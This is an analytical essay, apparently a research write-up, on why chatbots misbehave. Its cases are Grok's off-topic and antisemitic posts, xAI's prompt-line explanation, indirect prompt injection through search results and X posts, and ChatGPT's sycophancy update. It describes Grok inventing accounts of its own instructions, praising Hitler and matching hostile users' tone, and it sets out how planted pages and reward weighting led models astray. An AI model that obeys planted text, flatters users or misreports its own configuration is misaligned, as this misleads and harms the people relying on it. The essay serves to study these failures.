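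Even the location of the edit is somewhat uncertain. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, noticed that Grok's replies referred to something called a "Post Analysis". He suggested that a separate program with access to web and X search had received the instruction and passed its analysis into Grok's input. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, reports this theory, under which the main system prompt could have been clean throughout. February offers a precedent, since the line about Musk and Trump was in the instructions for search results. Fraser's version would still be a configuration-level cause, but publishing Grok's main prompt would not expose it. (Whether the prompts on GitHub matched those in use is a separate problem.)

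### Can Grok report its own instructions?

On the day of the incident, Grok told users that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to accept the genocide narrative (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*). Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton sociologist, got what Grok presented as the verbatim prompt, which included an order to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated." Many people thought Grok had already revealed the missing text. The text would explain the behavior, but Tufekci warned that Grok could have invented it.

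A chatbot can copy out its system prompt, as Bing's did, but it can also invent a convincing one. If a user asks why it keeps mentioning South Africa, the model produces a likely answer, and by Wednesday afternoon a likely answer was that someone had told it to. Grok could also search X, where people were proposing this explanation. Its replies to CNBC cited users' posts and news reports as grounds for suspecting "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data," which suggests it was inferring the cause from those sources rather than reading its instructions.

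Grok's later accounts contradicted the first. Its reply to CNBC on Thursday morning was that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. Another reply, which The Present Age (2025) reproduced, denied any directive from xAI and attributed the behavior to "an over-weighted subset of training data". The model has no record of its own training that could support this. After xAI's statement, Grok's replies, like the company, attributed the episode to an unauthorized modification of its prompt.

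Agreement across separate attempts is a better test of whether a prompt is real, because a model that invents a prompt is less likely to invent the same wording twice. In February, users who asked in different ways got the same distinctive line, and xAI then confirmed it. The text that Tufekci obtained has no such support. Fraser thought that its wording was not real but that Grok had pieced together roughly what had happened, which seems right.

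### The replies about the Holocaust

On May 15, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok answered that mainstream sources put the figure at six million, but expressed skepticism because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives." It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable, according to The Independent (2025). Nazi documents and demographic studies support the six million figure, and historians overwhelmingly accept it.

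More than a day later, Grok attributed its answer to a "programming error" of May 14 and wrote that an unauthorized change had made it question mainstream narratives. Several outlets treated this as xAI's explanation. The Guardian's headline, *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism* (Kassam, 2025), attributes the explanation to the firm, while the article attributes it to the chatbot. On May 19, The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the original answer was related to the edit. Grok's own accounts also conflicted, as Futurism (2025) found another reply in which it defended that answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

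The timing doesn't fit that account well, because the off-topic replies had stopped on Wednesday and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. The edit could have stayed in place after the off-topic replies stopped, or xAI could have reversed only part of it. But the reply could also have come from another part of the configuration. One of the prompts that xAI published told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and should not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." If that line produced the Holocaust reply, the fault lay in wording that the company had approved.

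By May 21, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, according to The Decoder. NZCity's reprint, dated May 25, describes the line about skepticism as still active. If both reports are right, the line alone did not reliably cause the fault, but a handful of checks could easily miss an occasional bad answer. xAI published no tests of Grok with and without that line or the May 14 edit.

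## What made Grok praise Hitler in July 2025?

On July 8, 2025, the @grok bot on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and told users how to break into a man's home. xAI blamed the bot's instructions, as it had after incidents in February and May, but this time it said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. It published the lines but not the experimental results. Many observers doubted that a few sentences could make a sound model behave this way, and some suspected xAI had also changed Grok's weights.

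### From Musk's announcement to the apology

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been "more frequent and deadly". Musk called this false, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it (Saeedy, 2025, *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*). On June 21 he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists some replies, including claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions.

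On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He did not say whether the company had retrained the model or only rewritten its instructions. Two days later, xAI uploaded a rewritten Grok prompt to GitHub. The new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

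At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7, xAI changed some of the software that feeds Grok. The next day Grok claimed to recognize a woman in a screenshot as an X user named Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods and added, "that surname? Every damn time". NPR found what appears to be the source video on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and Czopek describes the Steinberg account as a troll's. When users asked what the remark meant, Grok replied with antisemitic stereotypes. Another user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Others got it to write violent fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney, and list tools for breaking into his house.

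xAI said the faulty update was active for 16 hours, which would put the end at about 3 PM Pacific on July 8. Outside reports agree with that. NPR noticed that the bot stopped writing text on Tuesday afternoon and answered only with images, and later not at all. Czopek times a reply in which Grok disowned its earlier posts at around 6 PM Eastern, which is the same hour. Only xAI has vouched for the starting time.

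That evening the company said it now blocked hate speech before Grok posted. Overnight it deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, according to GitHub logs Saeedy consulted. On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and that night xAI launched its next model, Grok 4. xAI apologized and published its explanation late on July 11, US time (July 12 in Europe).

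### xAI's explanation

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of xAI's statement. xAI said it had updated a "code path" upstream of the bot, meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, which engineers had retired but not deleted, and these changed how the bot interpreted users' posts. On the morning of July 8, staff noticed the bad replies and ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which instructions were responsible.

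xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat information already in the post. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to ignore its "core values" for the sake of an engaging answer, to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread, and to go along with earlier posts when it should have refused.

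None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so on this account the hatred came from the threads. If a user posts an insult about people with Jewish surnames and tags @grok, the software puts the post and any earlier posts in the thread into the model's input, together with the three lines. A model that follows the second line will match the insult's tone. The third line discourages a bland summary, so the model has to add something new, which in a thread like this is most likely a worse remark of the same kind. The first line removes a reason to hold back. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so when the next user tags the bot, its input includes its own hostile post. Bing Chat may have built on its earlier replies in much the same way.

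The public posts fit this fairly well. The phrase "every damn time" appeared in the Steinberg reply and again in the answer about Hitler, which Grok posted under a comment on its behavior by Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right network Gab. Independent evidence also indicates that the bot copies the tone of the people it talks to. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from conversations with @grok between March and October 2025. They scored Grok's replies for toxicity with a program called Detoxify, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. Three annotators read all the flagged replies and found two common triggers. Some users had told Grok to play a character, and others had sworn at it and received the same language back.

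The study can't show how common the worst replies of July 8 were. Detoxify flagged no threats or attacks on people's identity in the whole collection, although such posts made the news that day. X had deleted many of them, so Migliarini and colleagues call their toxicity rate a lower bound. They had also halved their sampling in July to about 150 conversations every six hours, which comes to about 400 over the 16 hours in question.

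### How much did the ablations establish?

xAI mentioned ablations, which made this explanation look better tested than those for February and May. Ablation is the right method, but xAI did not say how many replies it generated, which threads it used, or how often the bad replies occurred with and without the lines.

Three prompt lines, each present or absent, give eight possible prompts. If the bot went wrong only when all three lines were present, removing any one would stop the misbehavior, so each would look like the cause. If any one line was enough, removing them one at a time would change nothing, and the engineers would have to test each line alone to discover this. xAI called all three lines "operative" but did not say which pattern it saw.

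Detecting rare faults also takes large samples. If a prompt produces praise for Hitler once in a thousand replies, the chance of seeing none in *n* replies is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to about 5% at *n* = 3,000. Comparing all eight prompts reliably would then take 24,000 replies. xAI has the computing power to do this quickly, but it was rushing to fix a public failure, and a team in that position may settle for a few dozen threads.

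In the last point of its statement, xAI blames an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, but the quoted words appear in none of the three lines it printed. They may loosely paraphrase the second line, or they may come from another deprecated instruction, since xAI referred to a "set" of them.

If the lines were "deprecated", xAI had presumably used them before, but there is no record of Grok calling itself MechaHitler then. Something else must have been different in July. It could have been the prompt that xAI rewrote on July 6, the weights, or the users, who tried hard to provoke the bot once word got round. Outsiders can't tell which, because xAI didn't say when the lines were last used or which version of Grok they were written for.

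### Was Grok only obeying its users?

Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially." Some of the posts support his explanation. The Ringer (2025) reports that a user asked Grok to say "Heil Hitler" on behalf of hedgehogs, and it did. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *No Grok No*, a commentary from that week, that posts can hide instructions to Grok that other readers don't see. A screenshot may therefore leave out part of what the bot was responding to.

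But nobody seems to have asked for the remark about the Steinberg surname. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, made a similar point in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. He thought Musk was not necessarily wrong, because it is hard to train a model to withstand every attempt at manipulation, but that manipulation didn't fully explain the pro-Nazi replies he had seen.

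Musk's explanation also doesn't identify where the compliance came from. A model can be too compliant because post-training rewarded it for pleasing people, which is a cause in the weights, or because its instructions were to match the user's tone. Two days later, xAI attributed Grok's compliance to its instructions.

### The line that observers blamed first

Before xAI's statement, most suspicion fell on the "politically incorrect" line, which was public on GitHub. xAI had added it two days before Grok's posts praising Hitler and deleted it the night they appeared. On July 10, Willison wrote in *14 posts tagged "grok"* that his best guess at the cause included this line and the one about media bias. Fortune (2025) had already reported that Grok had shifted to the right, and quoted Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, who thought the new prompt was more aggressive than earlier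 ones.

Wyatt Walls, the user who had posted the February instruction about Musk and Trump, noticed that xAI's rewrite had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web results. The removal could matter more than the new wording, because without that caution a bot will repeat more of what it finds on X.

xAI later blamed three different lines, which were missing from the prompts it had published, so the first suspect dropped out of the official account. The company even kept the idea. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reproduces the revised prompt, which still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims but now asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims."

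The nearest thing to an independent experiment on these published prompts came from New York Times reporters, who sent 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The reporters attached system prompts that xAI had used at different dates and compared the answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that when they asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May 16 prompt, but replied under the July 6 prompt that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

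FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without the published prompts, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral. So the prompts changed Grok's politics, though not always in the same direction.

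But a shift in opinions on a survey is much milder than praise for Hitler. The reporters asked plain questions without a hostile thread as context, and they did not test the three lines from the post-mortem. Their method also could not have detected a change in the weights, because they recreated past versions of Grok by swapping prompts and ran them all on whatever model the API served at the time of testing.

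### Could any model be pushed this far?

The software developer Ian Bicking objected to Willison's guess, and Willison added the objection to his post. Bicking thought it "very credulous" to blame the episode on a system prompt, because a small edit to the prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into racists and Nazis. Even if the edit did unlock the behavior, he argued, that would show that xAI took a much looser approach to safety than its competitors.

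The first half of this is a claim about other models, and Bicking did not report testing it. Mowshowitz made the same claim with great confidence, writing that the published line would not have had that effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but he was relying on experience. Messing agreed for a different reason. He said that relying on one system prompt to keep a model from writing Nazi rhetoric would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape," and that a developer who wanted to prevent it would use post-training or a hate-speech filter.

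All three were reacting to the published line, which calls for well-substantiated claims. They had not yet seen the lines in the post-mortem, which instruct the model to reflect the tone of whatever it is answering and are much more dangerous in a neo-Nazi's thread. The claim that other companies' models can't be pushed into such behavior is also too strong, given how early, unreleased snapshots of Claude Opus 4 responded to harmful system prompts.

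The second half of Bicking's objection still holds. Even if xAI's explanation is correct, it is bad news about the model. Grok 3 may have been like the permissive model in the earlier example, harmless until given a bad prompt. Removing the three lines would then end the trouble on X, but developers who used Grok 3 through the API could bring it back with similar instructions.

xAI's statement comes close to conceding this. It described the three lines as steering the bot to ignore its core values in certain circumstances. If those values came from training, then three sentences about style were enough to override them.

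### Did xAI change the weights too?

Several facts made people suspect that Grok's training had contributed to the posts. Musk had asked for politically incorrect material to train on, and two weeks later he announced a better Grok. On the evening of July 8, xAI promised to "update the model where training could be improved". Messing thought a change in pre-training or post-training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. Mowshowitz started from the assumption that fine-tuning was the main cause and that the other changes contributed.

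Mowshowitz also suggested that emergent misalignment could explain how a modest amount of training might have such broad effects. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to give harmful answers in one narrow field, such as programming, starts to give them in others, sometimes including praise for Nazis. Training Grok on crude political claims might have done something similar. However, CBS News notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the material Musk had collected.

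Walls suggested a more specific theory, that the bot might already have been running Grok 4 before its official launch. Read sets out Walls's reasoning in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* Early in the episode, Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as if it were Musk, and after the launch users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before giving its own. This evidence is thin, because a bot instructed to reply "just like a human" might easily adopt the voice of a person under discussion.

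The main evidence against new weights is where and when the fault appeared. Mowshowitz wrote that, by all reports, the public bot misbehaved and the private Grok chat did not. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that users could still talk to Grok privately after xAI had frozen its account on X, so the company evidently thought the private version was safe. If both versions ran on the same weights, the difference points strongly to the configuration. But xAI hasn't said that they did. Also, a private chat doesn't begin with a thread full of other people's insults, so the same weights could have behaved well there anyway.

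The timing is less clear than xAI's account implies. The worst posts fall within the 16 hours in that account, but *No Grok No* describes an escalation that began with milder answers. In one, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and in another it agreed with the claim that Jewish executives had filled Hollywood films with subversive themes. If Grok gave any of these answers before 11 PM on July 7, the deprecated instructions can't have caused them, but the July 6 prompt or new weights could have.

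A user known as Roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made an observation that supports the prompt as the cause. He thought it was very hard to instruct a model out of a worldview it learned in training, and that a model given such instructions becomes "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". Grok praised Hitler and, by that evening, condemned him "unequivocally". A model that xAI had successfully retrained to admire Nazis would probably have been more consistent.

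The events that followed can't show what caused the posts. Within about four days xAI added a filter, deleted the published line, removed the deprecated code, restructured the system around the bot and launched a new model. Any one of these changes might have stopped the posts, and xAI did not publicly try to separate their effects. The Decoder reports that on July 15 xAI went back to an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. It mentions no second outbreak, which is some evidence that this line was not enough to cause the posts, but by then nearly everything else had changed.

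### Nobody has published a re-run

No one appears to have published a test of the three lines on Grok 3 or any other model. There are therefore no independent results for checking xAI's claim about its own model or Bicking's claim about other companies' models.

The experiment was possible for several months. The three lines were public from July 12, 2025, and xAI still offered Grok 3 through its API in February 2026, when *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used it to study how chatbots adjust their answers to a user's politics. A researcher could have run a few hundred hostile threads through Grok 3 and two or three rival models, using the July 6 prompt with and without the three lines, and counted the hateful replies from each. The same study later reported that nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so outsiders can't now run the Grok half of the experiment. The study also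 found that Grok 3 and the later Grok 4.3 differed in whom they answered and in how far they accommodated liberal users, but the cause couldn't be determined from the data.

Even in 2025, the result would have been easier to interpret if the lines had worked. If Grok 3 had begun to praise Hitler once a tester added them, xAI's explanation would have gained strong support. If nothing had happened, xAI could have replied that the tester lacked the other deprecated instructions or didn't know exactly how its software had inserted them, or that the API model differed from the one behind the bot. Testing the rival models would have produced a clear result either way, because Bicking's objection implies that they would stay civil under the same lines.

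### What "independent of the underlying language model" can mean

xAI attributed the failure to the update to its upstream code and added, "This is independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok." KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the passage. Read narrowly, the sentence is about the update. On July 7 engineers changed some code, and the change did not touch the weights. This is plausible, and it fits the sudden start, the quick end and the reports that private Grok behaved normally. It also has a practical use, since it tells developers who run Grok through the API that this particular update did not reach them.

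The sentence leaves open whether xAI had changed the weights earlier, for instance before Musk's announcement on July 4. The weights must also have played a part in what happened, because the three lines act on a model through its weights. A model with stricter training might have read a neo-Nazi's thread, matched its informal style and still refused to praise Hitler.

In the ablations xAI described, engineers varied the wording of Grok's instructions to find the lines that caused the fault. They seem to have used the same model throughout, and if so, the ablations could not measure how much the model contributed. To show that the model was irrelevant, the engineers would have had to give the three lines to a different model, such as Grok 4, which they were about to launch, and find that it became just as hateful. Anthropic published this kind of comparison for Claude Code. xAI published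 no rate of hateful replies for even one model, so its statement supports only the narrower claim that the lines caused the fault in that model.

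## How can what a chatbot reads make it misbehave?

xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on three lines that told the bot to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which strangers had written. A chatbot with a search tool also reads news articles, jokes and user profiles that nobody at the company has checked. Any of them can cause a bad reply, even when the weights and the system prompt stay the same.

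### From a web page to a reply

When a question calls for a search, the model writes a query and the search tool returns a list of results, each with an address, a title, a short summary and sometimes the text of the page. The software adds all this to the model's input, and the model either searches again or writes its answer. The same input contains the system prompt, and a model must be trained to treat a stranger's page differently from its operator's instructions.

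The model may repeat a false or hateful passage as fact, because companies want chatbots with search to base their answers on the pages they find. It may also take a passage about itself as a description of who it is. A company trains a model before releasing it, so the weights contain nothing about how the public received it, and search results can fill the gap. The model may also follow a passage that someone wrote as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which Willison traces to a February 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues.

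These faults need different fixes. A company can reduce false answers by choosing its sources more carefully, but that won't stop a model from looking itself up. Neither better sources nor blocking those searches will stop it from obeying a stranger's command.

### Rocks, glue and Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google gave its US users AI Overviews, language-model summaries that appear above the search results. Within days people were sharing absurd examples. One summary used a satirical article to answer the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Another suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, a suggestion that PPC Land's *Explaining AI Overviews* traces to an old forum post.

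Google replied on May 30 in *AI Overviews*, explaining that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before, so there was almost no serious writing on the subject, which it calls a data void. A geological software provider had republished the satire on its website, and the summary linked to it. Google designed the summaries to show only information that top search results support, which it argues makes them less prone to invention than other chatbots. But a model that sticks to its sources will repeat a joke if that is the best available result.

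Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and user-written posts, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query where they weren't helping. The listed changes affect what the model reads and when it runs, and Google did not mention retraining the model. It also said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary had violated its content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it does not measure how often the summaries were wrong.

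### How often do chatbots repeat false material?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard blames web search for the increase. Over the same year, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

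Part of the rise in false claims came from the chatbots answering more questions. In August 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts and repeated false claims on 18% of all prompts, or about 26% of the prompts they answered. A year later they answered every prompt and repeated false claims on 35%. The rate among answered prompts rose by about 9 points, compared with 17 points among all prompts. NewsGuard published no comparison with search switched off, so we can't tell from its figures how much of that 9-point rise came from search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access also made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts.

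NewsGuard's rate does not describe ordinary use either. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), the testers asked about each of ten false claims neutrally, then as if the claim were true, and then in a way meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. That makes 30 prompts per chatbot, so a single answer moves a score by more than 3 percentage points. The Decoder gives the lowest rates as 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, or three and five bad answers. In January 2026, the overall rate for eleven chatbots on ten claims was a little over 28% (NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026)).

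NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test that made no attempt to evade safeguards. In mid-July 2026, journalists and NewsGuard's researchers put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, which stopped those failures but did not show that the system had improved.

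Some answers neither clearly endorsed a story nor rejected it. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a magazine that had never reported it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Answers like this may become more common as chatbots' mistakes end up on web pages that other chatbots read. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), a study of model-written falsehoods that return as source material, found that answers contained complete false claims more often but explicitly endorsed them less often.

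Controlled experiments come closer to measuring the effect of the page itself, because the researchers plant the false material and know the right answer. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built small artificial internets of invented people and events, and discarded questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. When one false article was placed at the top of the first set of search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available and the model could keep searching. This is close to a worst case, because a model with no training data on the subject can't check a page against anything it learned in training.

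In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models realistic requests for advice on health, money, law and consumer technology, and mixed planted pages into real search results. They counted how often the final answer endorsed what those pages promoted. Given the same planted material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed it in 264 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 31.4% of the time. The average across 13 models was 13.4%. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the researchers guaranteed that the planted pages would appear, but the gap between models suggests that a model's weights largely determine whether a bad page leads to a bad answer.

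Chen and colleagues also found that operator instructions telling three of the models to scrutinize their sources reduced the endorsements without eliminating them. A popular software framework for running AI agents protected two of the models but made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable to one kind of fake evidence.

### Grok 4 searches for itself

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of July 9, 2025, a day after the @grok bot had called itself MechaHitler, a name from the video game *Wolfenstein*. Users soon noticed that the new model had strange ways of answering questions about itself.

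According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, Grok 4 consistently replied "Hitler" when users asked for its surname and no other text. In a post reproduced by TechIssuesToday, Riley Goodside reported getting this answer from the $300-a-month version in five separate chats in a row. Five in a row would have had a 3% chance if the model gave that answer only half the time. On July 15, xAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that because Grok 4 has no surname, it searched the internet and found the viral meme. Grok was reading about its own earlier posts, much as Bing's search results had included stories about Bing.

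Grok 4 has looked up Elon Musk's views when asked for its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked about the same conflict and found that 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views (MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025)). Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes the model's reasoning as including the remark "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

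Grok 4 readily printed its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that xAI had instructed it to look to him. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked to Musk when asked for its own opinion. The effect of changing the question's wording supports his guess. When he replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok 4 ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

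xAI's statement of July 15 gave much the same explanation as Willison's. The company had already changed the prompt by then, and it made two fixes:

- For opinions, the prompt now said that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI.
- For questions about Grok itself, it said that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still talk Grok into looking itself up.

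These edits show that xAI could treat the problem through the configuration, but not that the configuration caused it. Nobody had instructed Grok 4 to consult Musk, so the habit probably came from training, and xAI seems to have agreed. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reproduces a comment from the updated prompt in which a developer called the behavior undesirable and wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." The surname answer also came partly from the weights. The meme supplied the word "Hitler", but the weights made the model search for a name it didn't have and accept what it found.

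### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

Grok is unusually exposed to indirect prompt injection because it searches X, where anyone can post. Willison called this one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for such attacks. In December 2024 he also highlighted a security researcher's report that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, which placed text chosen by users among the operator's instructions. The researcher had reported several weaknesses of this kind to xAI, which closed every report as "Informational".

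Models have become better at ignoring planted commands, at least in tests. Chen and colleagues found that text written as an instruction succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the most effective kind of fake evidence. But the commands in such a test are fixed, and a determined attacker would keep changing the wording.

The press treated an episode in mid-August 2026 as prompt injection. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that users filled their X profiles with offensive statements and asked Grok to repeat them word for word. Grok then posted, under its own name, a call for Musk's assassination and a baseless accusation that he had committed a sex crime. X deleted posts and banned some of the accounts.

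When users asked what had happened, Grok's replies attributed it to "prompt injection", and xAI issued no formal statement. The label doesn't fit well, because the profiles reportedly contained slogans, not commands to the model. Users openly told Grok to repeat the slogans, and it did. There is also little sign that Grok adopted them, since a bot can copy a sentence on request without treating it as true. The failure was that neither Grok nor any filter stopped the text from appearing as a post by Grok, where readers would see an accusation without the request that produced it.

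Filtering Grok's replies could have blocked these posts, and so could training the model to refuse to copy threats. xAI hasn't said that it did either.

### How to recognize the cause

A visible search trace is the quickest clue to whether something a chatbot read shaped its reply. Within a day or so of Grok 4's launch, people using the Grok app could see from its traces that it was searching for Musk's posts. Developers using the model through the API couldn't see its reasoning. A list of citations is weaker evidence than a trace, because the cited pages may not support the reply. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) broke summaries from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. Someone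 tracing an alarming reply therefore has to open the cited page and look for the passage. If it isn't there, the model may have misread the page or added the claim itself.

Asking the same question with search turned off is a stronger test, provided the tester repeats it often enough to compare how often the fault occurs with and without search. The fault doesn't need retrieved content if it persists, and probably does if it disappears, although turning off search can also change the system prompt. A better-controlled test keeps the prompt and model the same and replaces only the suspect page with a harmless one.

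Dates can rule out some explanations without testing. xAI launched Grok 4 a day after the MechaHitler posts, so the model almost certainly did not learn the meme from news coverage during training. This supports xAI's explanation that a search supplied the surname. The evidence is weaker if Wyatt Walls was right that the bot was already running Grok 4 on July 8, because the same weights would then have produced the name that day and might have produced it again without a search. Asking Grok 4 for its surname many times without a search tool would have settled this, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

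Testers can also give the suspect text to other companies' models. If most of them repeat it, the text is persuasive or the question invites it, and the operator should look first at the chatbot's sources. If only one does, changing the model would help more than removing the page, since there will be other pages like it. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, or propaganda may have dominated the search results for certain stories because little reliable reporting existed. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found that chatbots make more errors when reliable sources are scarce. He and others also found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, so the same article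 can correct a chatbot through search results now and through its weights after the next training run.

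## Was ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 caused by its training or its prompt?

xAI blamed instructions and search results for most of Grok's failures. When ChatGPT began to flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI blamed its own training, a more awkward admission because a company cannot retrain a model overnight. But for several days the only technical evidence outsiders had was a leaked change to the system prompt, and some published accounts named that prompt as the cause.

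### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, and complaints started almost at once. VentureBeat (2025) reports that ChatGPT called a user's joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and worth a $30,000 investment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth.

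OpenAI watched early usage for two days, then edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began returning to an earlier version of the model, spreading the change over about 24 hours to avoid causing new problems. It published a short explanation on Tuesday night and a longer one on May 2.

### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT to those it already used for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." (Sycophancy is the field's word for flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.)

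OpenAI has not published how it combines its signals. The simplest method, a weighted average, is enough to show how a signal can lose influence without changing. Suppose the model writes two replies to the earlier question about investing in a brother's restaurant, one frank about the risk and one full of praise. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total, 80% primary and 20% thumbs | Total, 60% primary and 40% thumbs |
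|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The frank reply always scores higher on the primary signal, but the flattering reply scores higher overall when the thumbs signal gets more than a third of the weight. Training therefore makes the frank reply more likely when the thumbs signal gets a fifth of the weight, and the flattering reply more likely when it gets two-fifths.

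This also shows how changes that pass their own tests can fail together. Suppose each of two changes moved a fifth of the weight toward something that rewards praise. Engineers who tested either change alone would see the frank reply score higher, but with both changes the flattering reply would. The April update also included work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model toward flattery. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data could make a model more flattering.

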